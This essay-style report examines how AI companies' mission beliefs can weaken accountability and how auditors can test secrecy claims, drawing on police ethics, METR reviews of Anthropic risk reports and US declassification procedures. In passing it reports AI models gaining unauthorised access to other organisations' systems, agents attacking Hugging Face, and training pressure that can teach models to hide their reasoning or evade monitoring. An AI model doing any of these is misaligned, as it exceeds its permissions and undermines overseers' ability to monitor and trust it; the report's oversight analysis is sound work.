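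## How belief in a protective mission can weaken accountability

An employee may keep something from an auditor even if he has no fear for his job. He may sincerely believe that his company's work will save lives and that the auditor is getting in the way. His reasoning might run like this:

1. The mission is vital.
2. His organisation is the one best able to carry it out.
3. Whatever weakens the organisation therefore endangers the public.
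4. Scrutiny weakens it, by taking up time, helping rivals or producing bad headlines.
5. Resisting scrutiny therefore protects the public.

When the stakes are very high, the argument for avoiding oversight can seem overwhelming. Suppose someone at an AI company believes that an AI catastrophe could kill all eight billion people, and that the company lowers the chance of one by a percentage point if it stays ahead of less careful rivals. By this reasoning, keeping the lead saves 80 million lives in expectation. An audit with a 1% chance of ending that lead would mean 800,000 more expected deaths, and a rule about candour looks trivial by comparison.

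But he has left out the audit's possible benefits. Suppose the audit also has a 1% chance of finding and correcting a fault that would have raised the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point. It would then save 800,000 expected lives, which cancels the harm he counted. Whether the audit is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to find a serious fault, and someone who joined the company because he trusts it will probably underestimate that chance.

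### Noble-cause corruption

Police researchers use the term *noble-cause corruption* for rule-breaking by officers who are pursuing an end they think is good, rather than money. Much of the discussion goes back to the 1971 film *Dirty Harry*, in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to find a girl who is trapped underground and running out of air. Klockars (1980) argued in *The Dirty Harry Problem* that an officer faces a genuine dilemma when only dirty means will achieve an urgent and unquestionably good end, because he will be guilty of some wrong whether he uses them or walks away.

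Klockars worried most about officers who think they have escaped the dilemma of using dirty means for a good end, because they will use those means too readily. He concluded that police who use dirty means must be punished even when the end is good. The prospect of punishment gives an officer a reason to make sure the emergency is real, though it seems harsh on one who may have made the better choice.

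Withholding information from an overseer seldom meets Klockars's conditions. Even when the danger is real, there is usually a legitimate way to avoid it, such as letting the auditor read the report in a secure room.

Evidence that noble-cause corruption is common comes mostly from inquiries and surveys. The Mollen Commission, which investigated the New York police, reported in 1994 that many officers of all ranks saw nothing really wrong with altering facts to fight crime. In a national survey that Weisburd and colleagues published in 2000, about 43% of 925 US officers agreed that always following the rules is incompatible with getting the job done. Harrison, then a police chief, treated such conduct as an unstated norm in *Noble Cause Corruption and Police Ethic* (1999).

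None of this evidence measures how often a noble motive causes misconduct. Officers who get caught have an incentive to say they were protecting the public, and those who misled judges about Stingrays may have been protecting the public, their cases or both. Police Chief Magazine's *Unconstitutional Policing* adds that officers are tempted into misconduct when they see no administrative accountability. If so, belief in a protective mission and a lack of oversight reinforce each other.

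### Moral licensing

Noble-cause corruption concerns the good that someone expects to do, whereas *moral licensing* is the claim that past good conduct makes people freer to behave badly. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* describes two ways this might work. People may build up moral *credits*, so that they know an act is wrong but feel they have earned the right to do it. For example, an AI company might think it has published enough this year to justify refusing one request. People may instead acquire moral *credentials*, which change how they interpret the act. The company might then assume that its refusal must be about safety because it is a safety company.

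In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies of whether people behave worse after doing something good, with 7,397 participants in total, and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen participant who had first done something good would behave worse than one who had not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

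Blanken and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had left null results unpublished. When Kuper and Bott corrected for this in 2019, one statistical method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another reduced it to practically zero (−0.05).

New experiments gave even less support for licensing. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, picked studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, two showed licensing, one of them only marginally. Five showed the opposite, with good conduct leading to more good conduct, and 18 showed neither effect.

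In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 115 experiments, separating those in which other people could see what participants did. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 when others were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. Their explanation is that people may behave a little worse once they have a good reputation because they expect others to forgive them, whereas an anonymous online participant has no reputation to rely on. However, the observed experiments could have differed from the others in some other way that explains the result.

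Only a few studies look at companies. *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) examined 49 Fortune 500 firms and found that those with more socially responsible conduct later treated their stakeholders more irresponsibly. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public. But the sample is small, and other explanations are possible, such as firms that expect trouble investing in good works beforehand as insurance.

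Nobody has tested moral licensing in an AI company. These companies are watched closely and care about their reputations, and the effect seems to hold up under similar conditions. But the experiments measured small lapses by individuals, and Rotella and colleagues say that people won't steal a car after donating to charity. The research is too weak to support a prediction that a safety-minded developer will behave worse than others, but it does give a reason not to accept a developer's good record as an answer to a question about a particular document.

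### OpenAI's mission and its critics

Noble-cause reasoning fits AI companies better than moral licensing does, because some of them say openly that their success serves the public.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that every version in the company's tax filings referred to safe AI until the latest, which covers 2024 and says only that OpenAI aims to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, warned that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. OpenAI has said that the words changed "to serve the same goal".

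An earlier deletion matters more for oversight. The first version, from 2016, said OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but that sentence was gone by 2020.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the threat to shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. The terms may have begun as ordinary corporate caution, but they silenced the people best able to say whether the company was keeping to its mission.

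A year later OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general to defend a plan to restructure the company. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that the letter named Elon Musk nearly twenty times and complained that legal arguments against the plan echoed those of competitors. The complaint had some basis, since Musk owned a rival and was suing OpenAI. But the critics also included a coalition of California charities and a separate group, Not For Private Gain, which said it had taken no money from competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one. Even if a rival had made the same argument, the attorney general would still have needed to know whether it was correct.

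### Anthropic's case for building what it warns about

Anthropic builds advanced AI, which it says could be catastrophic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this strategy in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He says Anthropic can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that it is possible to build the technology responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

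If powerful AI is coming anyway, the public may be better off with a careful developer among the leaders. But this argument treats the developer's commercial success as a safety benefit, so almost anything that slows the company can count as a danger. *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable, but here the company estimates both.

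Rivals can also copy a company's weaker rules. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to add a looser "compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding rules for models used internally. OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026. A Not For Private Gain (2026) report that Calvin co-wrote calls this document a watered-down version of OpenAI's own safety framework. Both companies were responding to new laws, so OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic.

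Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Axios quoted the new wording, under which Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful ones carry on. But each company could say the same about the others, and then none would pause. The new condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, which outsiders can't check without knowing what it and its rivals have yet to release.

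In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he said both companies were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety. Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as setting out when to slow down, though by then the policy required less than it once had.

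### The "not a safe AI company" statement

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

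The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, said the signatories all understood how dangerous it is when a company "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His description is almost a definition of noble-cause corruption. The range of signatories shows that distrust is widespread, but their signatures are not evidence of what happens inside the company, and some signatories have founded or run other AI companies.

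Anthropic did weaken its pause commitment, but the charge that it did so "quietly" is hard to defend, because the press could quote the new policy within about a week. The lobbying charge is more complicated. A draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law leaked in October, after Anthropic had given it to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put into legal language ideas the company had promoted publicly for months. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

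Amodei also lists choices that he says cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei accepts that the company handled some things badly. One was a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, stating that incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Another was its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

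Anthropic replied more broadly in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), where a spokesperson said the company wanted to show that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision".

Observers disagree about whether Anthropic believes its own argument. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls its safety commitments a "veneer" used for marketing. A commentator quoted in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, on the writer Molly White's website, thinks the safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". An auditor would ask for the same documents whether or not the company is sincere. Sincerity does matter inside the company, because employees who believe in a mission may object when their employer abandons it.

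### A mission as a standard to enforce

Coxon's resignation is an example of that. Outsiders can also use a company's stated mission to hold it to account. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges the company by the worldview its own leaders express. When researchers objected in June 2026 that Anthropic had obscured when Fable 5's safeguards were active, the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). In 2024, Anthropic also dropped the non-disparagement clauses it had put in some severance agreements, and a co-founder wrote that they conflicted with its mission.

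Some psychological research supports this view. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the research, concludes that people are more likely to keep behaving well when they connect their past good deeds to their values, and more likely to feel free to behave worse when they think concretely about what they have achieved. A company might therefore do better to remind staff what it stands for than to list its good deeds.

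The best evidence comes from the law. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in its restructuring, and in 2025 they obtained 20 concessions. An ordinary software company would not have had to make such concessions to them. OpenAI's directors must now consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. This duty also addresses part of Ebrahim's complaint, because it covers safety even though the mission statement no longer mentions safety.

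A mission is much less useful when the company can rewrite it or when outsiders cannot see whether the company is following it. *Not For Private Gain* reviewed each concession and often had to mark it "presumed compliant" because the relevant facts were not public.

### Boards and trusts as internal guardians

Both companies have internal bodies meant to protect the mission from commercial pressure. Each has real powers, but needs information to use them well.

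| Guardian | Main power | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt a model's release | Full test results, and reports of incidents as they happen, including those staff think minor |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | How directors handled conflicts between safety and revenue, and any request from the committee that the company resisted |
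| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the company's directors | The evidence behind changes to safety policy, the company's estimate of its lead, and objections from staff |

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to models, had caused others by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. But outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff for overseeing the company, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

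As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The other directors would therefore be checking decisions they had helped make. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Formal power may also fail in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. About 90% of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. OpenAI has denied that employees backed him for financial reasons. A former employee who signed the letter supporting him disagreed, saying people had millions of dollars at stake in a share sale.

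Even with more money and staff, an internal guardian with a duty to the mission can reason as the committed employee does, and decide that the company must stay ahead and an awkward finding should therefore stay private. An outside regulator has no such duty to the company's success, and can compare the company with its rivals. Internal guardians can still act earlier than a regulator, and on information too dangerous to send outside. They would do this better if outside evaluators reported to them directly, before management could edit the findings.

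## Tests an evaluator can apply to a secrecy claim

Company directors, trustees and hired auditors may be told that a finding is too dangerous to share. They need a way to check this claim without reading the finding. Judges have faced the same problem for centuries and, Wexler argues, have mostly handled it badly.

### Why a good reason is not a test

In the treason proceedings against Bishop Atterbury in 1723, a witness testified about the meaning of coded letters seized from the mail. When the defence asked how he had decoded them, he refused to answer because doing so would "instruct ill-designing men to contrive more difficult cyphers", and his testimony was accepted anyway. His reason for secrecy was good, but it would have been equally good if he had only guessed what the letters meant.

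Wexler finds a similar weakness in the law enforcement privilege today. Federal appeal courts have turned the reason for the privilege into the test for it, so a method qualifies if disclosure could make it less effective. Almost every method passes this test, since even knowing that police stop cars or use sniffer dogs could help a smuggler. Courts have left open the possibility that the privilege protects even the type of battery in a recording device. In practice, she writes, the main limit on the privilege may be whether police can physically keep a method secret while using it.

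The AI company in the invented case gives the same kind of reason. It says its forty-page report describes ways around the safeguards, but almost any honest document about safeguards does that.

### How the organisation treated the secret before anyone asked

Wexler would have judges look at what police did with the information before the dispute began. A judge would ask who had access, whether those people had signed nondisclosure agreements and had to return the material, where the police stored it, and whether they logged or supervised its use. If the police had not taken reasonable care, the judge would normally order disclosure. If they had, she would compare their precautions with those she could impose through a protective order. If hers were at least as strict, disclosure would add no significant risk of a leak, and she would normally order it.

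In *Pirosko*, where the courts refused to let the defence test an internet monitoring program, the developer claimed on its website to have trained more than 10,000 officers in 102 countries. Wexler infers that nothing stronger than a contract could have bound those officers to secrecy. A defence expert who leaked the program, by contrast, could have been jailed for contempt of court.

The more people already know a secret, the less one more reader proportionally adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose 300 employees can open a file, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. The chance that somebody leaks it is about 26%, and adding an equally trustworthy auditor raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If only two people can open the file, adding the auditor raises the risk by half, from 0.2% to 0.3%.

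In *United States v. Budziak*, prosecutors said the FBI had created a surveillance program and that disclosing its features would jeopardise investigations. The defence won on appeal in 2012, and the trial court then ordered the FBI to disclose the source code under a protective order. Two months later the FBI admitted that it did not have the code or know where it was. A private contractor had written the program, the contractor's staff had dispersed, and the FBI could not say whether any of them had kept copies. The case ended in dismissal. A judge who had asked at the start how the FBI stored the code could have learned years earlier that the FBI did not have it.

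Police can answer questions in open court about how a document was stored, because saying it was in a safe does not reveal its contents. The defence can cross-examine the officer, and an appeal court gets a proper record to review. Other areas of law already use this kind of test. One company lost its trade secret claim because it had let employees take the information home and keep it after they left.

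Past conduct is also harder to fake than testimony, since an organisation would have to start pretending before it knew there would be a dispute. Secrecy is burdensome, because an organisation that guards a method must limit who uses it, track copies and sometimes turn away useful partners. It will usually accept this burden if a leak would destroy the method, but not if everyone already knows about the method. Wexler draws here on the economist Michael Spence's work on signalling, in which a costly signal is informative when it is less costly for those who have the quality they are advertising.

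Her test can also help a judge recognise when security precautions are for show. A government agent may arrive handcuffed to a briefcase and ask the judge to close the blinds before reading. These precautions are less convincing if the agency's own staff read the same papers without them.

### Where past safeguards mislead

An organisation can be careless with a secret that really is dangerous. Wexler replies that disclosure under a protective order creates only a risk of a leak, that losing in court would teach police to be more careful, and that judges could still make exceptions. The point about teaching care is less persuasive for a document that could help someone make a toxin, because the public would be put at risk to teach the company a lesson.

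Organisations can also guard things that are not dangerous to anyone else. Officers who know they have broken the law have good reason to lock up the evidence from the start, and Wexler concedes that her test may not catch them. She therefore treats strict safeguards as necessary for a claim but not sufficient. This matters especially for AI companies, which protect trade secrets whether or not anyone could get hurt. If a company guards a training method closely, an auditor can infer that it values the method, but not that the public is in danger.

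The test is least reliable for newly discovered dangers. Police know from the first day that an informant's name is sensitive, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Suppose the toxin team keeps its notes on a shared drive for three weeks because nothing it tries gets past the safeguards. On day 22, an attempt succeeds. The notes now need strict protection despite their history of lax security, so the auditor should ask what the company did once it knew. Moving the notes to a secure machine that evening would support its claim, but waiting until the day after she asked to see them would not.

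### METR's four criteria for redactions

Wexler wrote her test for an overseer who has not seen the material. METR uses a different set of criteria when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, because it can compare the full text with the public version. It considers:

- *scope*, meaning the general nature and extent of the redactions;
- *justification*, or whether it agrees with the reasons the company has given publicly;
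- *balance* between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- *materiality*, or whether the redacted text bears on any of its substantive disagreements with the report.

METR first used these tests in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had redacted technical details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and how its internal research was going. METR accepted all the redactions, but some were material. METR relied partly on redacted information when it agreed that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. It asked Anthropic to summarise this information, and the public report then disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing used for training. Readers learned what kind of evidence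 existed and who had seen it, but not the figure, which METR could not directly verify.

A redaction can be proper even when the conclusion depends on the redacted material, but readers need to know that it does.

The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report mattered less. METR accepted all five because publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. It found the four intellectual property labels appropriate, even though one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. Its reservations were small: it suggested a fuller label for the public safety redaction and thought part of one passage could have been public.

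A materiality test covers only what the company knows and passes on. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic (2026) explains that its first search for such incidents, a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed this one, and that it found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. METR could not have learned of the incident from the redacted passages when it finished its review in March, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

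METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* illustrates why counting redactions is misleading. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. There were no redactions for METR to comment on, but the argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the details of an internal survey of 16 employees. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this evidence.

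The report with no redactions left out more that mattered than the report with five. In it, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the surrounding software. METR saw the questionnaire and found that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five employees had first chosen a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. According to the summary of METR's original review (METR, 2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as months of public use.

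Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews, so readers might wonder whether it would have allowed harsher ones. But it let METR announce that the reviews were under way, which would have made it obvious if one went unpublished, and it did not block the finding that its evidence was inadequate. METR has also condensed the materiality criterion into a single sentence, which it used for the Hugging Face investigation and in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where the sentence covered four companies at once.

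### Five questions about the claim itself

An overseer who can't read the material can't judge its materiality. She can still ask how the claim works.

If only particular passages are harmful, the organisation can usually remove them and release the rest. Refusing to do so suggests that it also wants to protect something else. Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August 2026 risk report. It had a Claude model review the report, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review rated the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The review also argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested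 an outside review but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared.

This test can give the wrong result because the position of a redaction may reveal sensitive information. A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the August report lists ten controls that protect model weights and withholds caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. If Anthropic had blacked out each caveat beside its control, a thief would have known which six controls to try first.

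A second sign is that the organisation publishes favourable information of the same kind as it withholds. If a failure rate is dangerous to reveal, it should be dangerous whether it is high or low. Anthropic disclosed how many transcripts it had searched and that it had found three incidents. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and dates the search covered, what prompts the models were given, and whether there were more incidents (there was a fourth). The models and dates would hardly help an attacker, and without them readers can't tell how reassuring the large number of transcripts is.

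The prompts might contain working instructions for an attack, and bad results are often more dangerous to publish than good ones for the same reason. The auditor should therefore compare information of the same kind, such as this year's failure rate with last year's.

An evaluator can also offer to meet the organisation's objection and see whether the reason changes. If the concern is real, dealing with it should weaken the objection. Roche instead kept finding new reasons to withhold its Tamiflu data. In *United States v. Ocasio* (2013), prosecutors said that they did not know how a surveillance program worked and that a private vendor controlled it. When the defence subpoenaed the vendor, the prosecutors claimed that the government's privilege protected the program. The judge was annoyed and ruled that the privilege covered only government documents. Wexler disagrees with that limit because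 a leak does the same damage whoever holds the secret. The prosecutors' second claim could therefore have been right, even though their change of position looked bad.

An organisation's stated reasons for secrecy may change innocently, for example when its lawyers get involved late and add a sincere reason of their own. A change is more suspicious when the new reason was available from the start but appeared only after the old one had failed.

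The auditor should also ask when the secrecy will end. The European Ombudsman wanted drug companies to name in advance the event that would end each redaction. An AI company can often name such an event too, such as the repair of a flaw. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that the law enforcement privilege lapses after a reasonable period. But some secrets need protecting for decades. California courts have protected the location of hidden serial numbers on cars since at least 1976, and instructions for making a toxin will still be dangerous in twenty years. In such cases the organisation can at least set a date to review whether the secrecy is still needed.

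The last test is whether showing the information to a reviewer bound to secrecy would create the same danger as publishing it. Anthropic withheld details of how someone could disable its internal monitoring so that the details would not end up in search engines or in the training data of future models. That is a good reason to keep them off a website, but not to withhold them from a reviewer who reads them in a locked room and leaves without a copy.

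People bound by rules can still break them. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to Claude Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An auditor in a supervised room is a much smaller risk, so the secrecy claim should be tested against the arrangement the auditor is offering.

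### Applying the tests to the withheld report

The auditor in the invented case can ask all of these questions before she reads a page of the report.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company already guard the report as strictly as she would? | It valued the secret, perhaps only for commercial reasons | Letting her read it would probably add little risk |
| Can it remove the dangerous passages? | It should give her the rest | The whole report may need protection, at least from the public |
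| Does it publish failure rates when they are good? | The rate itself is probably not the danger | Its policy is at least even-handed |
| Did its reason change after she met the objection? | The first reason may not have been the main one | It may be sincere, but could still be mistaken |
| Can it say what would end the secrecy? | She can check later whether it kept its word | The danger is lasting, or nobody has thought about it |
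| Would her reading it under supervision create the same danger? | It has a case for excluding her | It has a case only for keeping the report from the public |

The last question is the most useful in this case because she never asked the company to publish anything. If the company has no answer, she should get to read the report, even if every page is dangerous. If it has one, she can ask for the pages without attack methods, or for a reviewer whom both sides trust more.

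### Counting each fact once

Suppose the company does badly on four questions. It won't release the report with the dangerous passages removed, and it won't let the evaluator read it in a locked room. It first cited public danger as its reason for secrecy but now cites legal privilege. It also published last year's failure rate, which was low.

Suppose too that she first thought the claim was equally likely to be sound or exaggerated, and that each of these signs is three times as common when a claim is exaggerated. If the signs were independent, she could multiply the ratios, and the odds that the claim is exaggerated would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

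Then she learns that the company's lawyers took over on Thursday afternoon and told staff to give outsiders nothing. That instruction explains why the company refused to redact, refused the locked room and gave a new reason. She should therefore replace the three ratios with one, for how much more often companies with exaggerated claims give such an instruction than other companies do. Cautious lawyers also give it when the claims are not exaggerated, so the ratio may be only 1.5. Combined with the published failure rate, the odds that the claim is exaggerated are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

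These figures are invented, but the method works without exact numbers. She can write the fact that explains each bad answer beside it. If the same fact explains three answers, they count as one sign, not three. She should also count the company's good answers in its favor, since an auditor who records only bad ones will become more suspicious of everyone she examines.

An estimate of 82% gives her good grounds to insist on seeing the report, but not to accuse the company of lying. This is partly because the figure is the chance that the claim is exaggerated, and people can exaggerate by accident.

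### Carelessness and bad faith

The lawyers in the example may never have opened the report. In *Budziak*, the FBI presumably did not mean to lose track of its source code either, but its carelessness undermined its claim that the code needed strict protection.

Anthropic made several errors in its dealings with METR that might look like concealment if taken one at a time. In 2025 it told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In 2026 the company miscounted the survey answer and missed the fourth incident.

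All three errors made Anthropic's models look safer. But the company also told METR privately about an error that had made a model look more dangerous. It said there had been problems with its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested.

If honest errors are equally likely to favor the company or count against it, at least three out of four will favor it about 31% of the time. That pattern is therefore weak evidence of bias, and weaker still because reviewers look hardest for errors that make a model seem safe. A long run of errors in the company's favor would be harder to explain as honest mistakes.

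Even a careless error counts against a secrecy claim, because a company that misdescribes its own evidence by accident may also misjudge the danger of disclosing it. Whether the error was careless or dishonest, the remedy is to let someone else examine the evidence. To show bad faith, the auditor would need evidence of what people knew, such as an email discussing how bad the failure rate would look. The company's response when she points out a mistake is also useful evidence, though a dishonest company may correct a mistake once it is caught.

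Corrections can make it harder for readers to judge a company's record, because the final document no longer contains the mistakes. After Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) published its reviews of both drafts and recommended reading the earlier review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

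## Reviewers who can see what the public cannot

METR noticed the miscounted survey answer only because it had seen the questionnaire, which the public had not seen. Courts and governments have long settled secrecy disputes in a similar way, by letting an outsider read the disputed material, forbidding her to repeat it, and relying on her verdict. How much to trust that verdict depends mainly on who picked her, whether she can overrule the organisation, and how much she can say afterwards.

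### Four procedures

The US government uses all four of the procedures in this table.

| Procedure | Who picks the reviewer | Who can overrule the organisation | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| In camera review | The court, usually at random from its judges | The judge, subject to appeal | The ruling, sometimes with passages removed, and anything she orders released |
| Itemised list | Nobody, since the organisation writes the list for its opponent and the judge | The judge, if the reasons are inadequate | Usually the list itself |
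| Appeal panel | Each department names its own member | The panel, by majority vote, unless the President reverses it | The outcome and any released text, with little reasoning |
| On-site inspection | The inspecting office, which sends its own staff | The office, which can require an agency to declassify information | A summary of the faults |

In camera review is common when someone sues for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The judge first reads the agency's sworn reasons for refusing. If they don't satisfy her, she can order the agency to bring the documents to her chambers, where she compares each passage with the exemption the agency has claimed. Congress wrote this power into the Act in 1974, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not let judges inspect classified documents. A judge who reads the documents avoids the mistake in *Reynolds*, where the Supreme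 Court ruled on an accident report without reading it. But the requester's lawyer is usually absent from the review, as defence lawyers are in criminal cases, so there may be nobody to point out that a supposedly secret fact has already been in a newspaper. If there are thousands of pages, the judge may have time to read only a sample.

An itemised list of what is being withheld lets the requester dispute each omission. American lawyers call it a *Vaughn index*, after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who sued for government personnel reports. The agency had claimed in general terms that the law exempted them from disclosure. In 1973 a federal appeals court objected that Vaughn could not dispute the contents of documents he had never seen, and told the agency to itemise what it was withholding and justify each part. In the invented case, the company might describe pages 12 to 14 as working prompts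 that a reader could reuse. It would then need a separate reason for withholding the table of failure rates on page 15, and would struggle to find one. But an organisation can still copy the same vague sentence into every entry, and one that refuses to confirm that the records exist can't produce a list at all.

The appeal panel handles classified documents, many of them decades old. National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals* sets out the steps:

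1. The requester asks an agency to review a document for declassification.
2. If the agency refuses, she appeals within the agency.
3. If that fails, she has 60 days to appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. She can also go there directly if the agency takes more than a year over her request, or more than 180 days over her appeal.
4. The panel obtains the document and votes. Reversing the agency takes a majority of the members present.
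5. The agency then has 60 days to ask the President to overrule the panel.

The members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House's national security staff. The CIA also votes when its own information is at stake. All the members are government officials, but an agency that wants to keep a secret has only one vote. According to Unredacted, the blog of a private research group whose historians file many of these appeals, the other members often outvote the CIA or the Defense Department when either withholds an entire document that is 30 or 40 years old. In 1998, for example, the panel released in full a 1964 memo to President Johnson about the emergency use of nuclear weapons, after defence agencies had withheld its substance.

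The other three procedures start only when somebody complains about a refusal, but inspectors can find faults that no requester knows about. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system and provides the panel's staff, inspected five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and read nine classification guides line by line. These guides tell officials what to classify. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) states that all but one were deficient. Three of them gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the user.

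### What happens when someone rechecks

By the end of the 2015 fiscal year, the appeal panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more text from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full. By late 2019 the total had reached 3,168 documents, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The panel had released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and had upheld the agency's decision on 803. At both dates, about 75% of the documents reviewed had been released with at least some new text. The yearly share varies more. It was 53% in 2019 and 79% in 2024, when the panel reviewed only 33 documents.

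Of the 436 pages the panel reviewed in 2024, it released 140 in full. Another 258 belonged to documents it released only in part. A partial release can be a single sentence, so these figures make the agencies look somewhat worse than they are.

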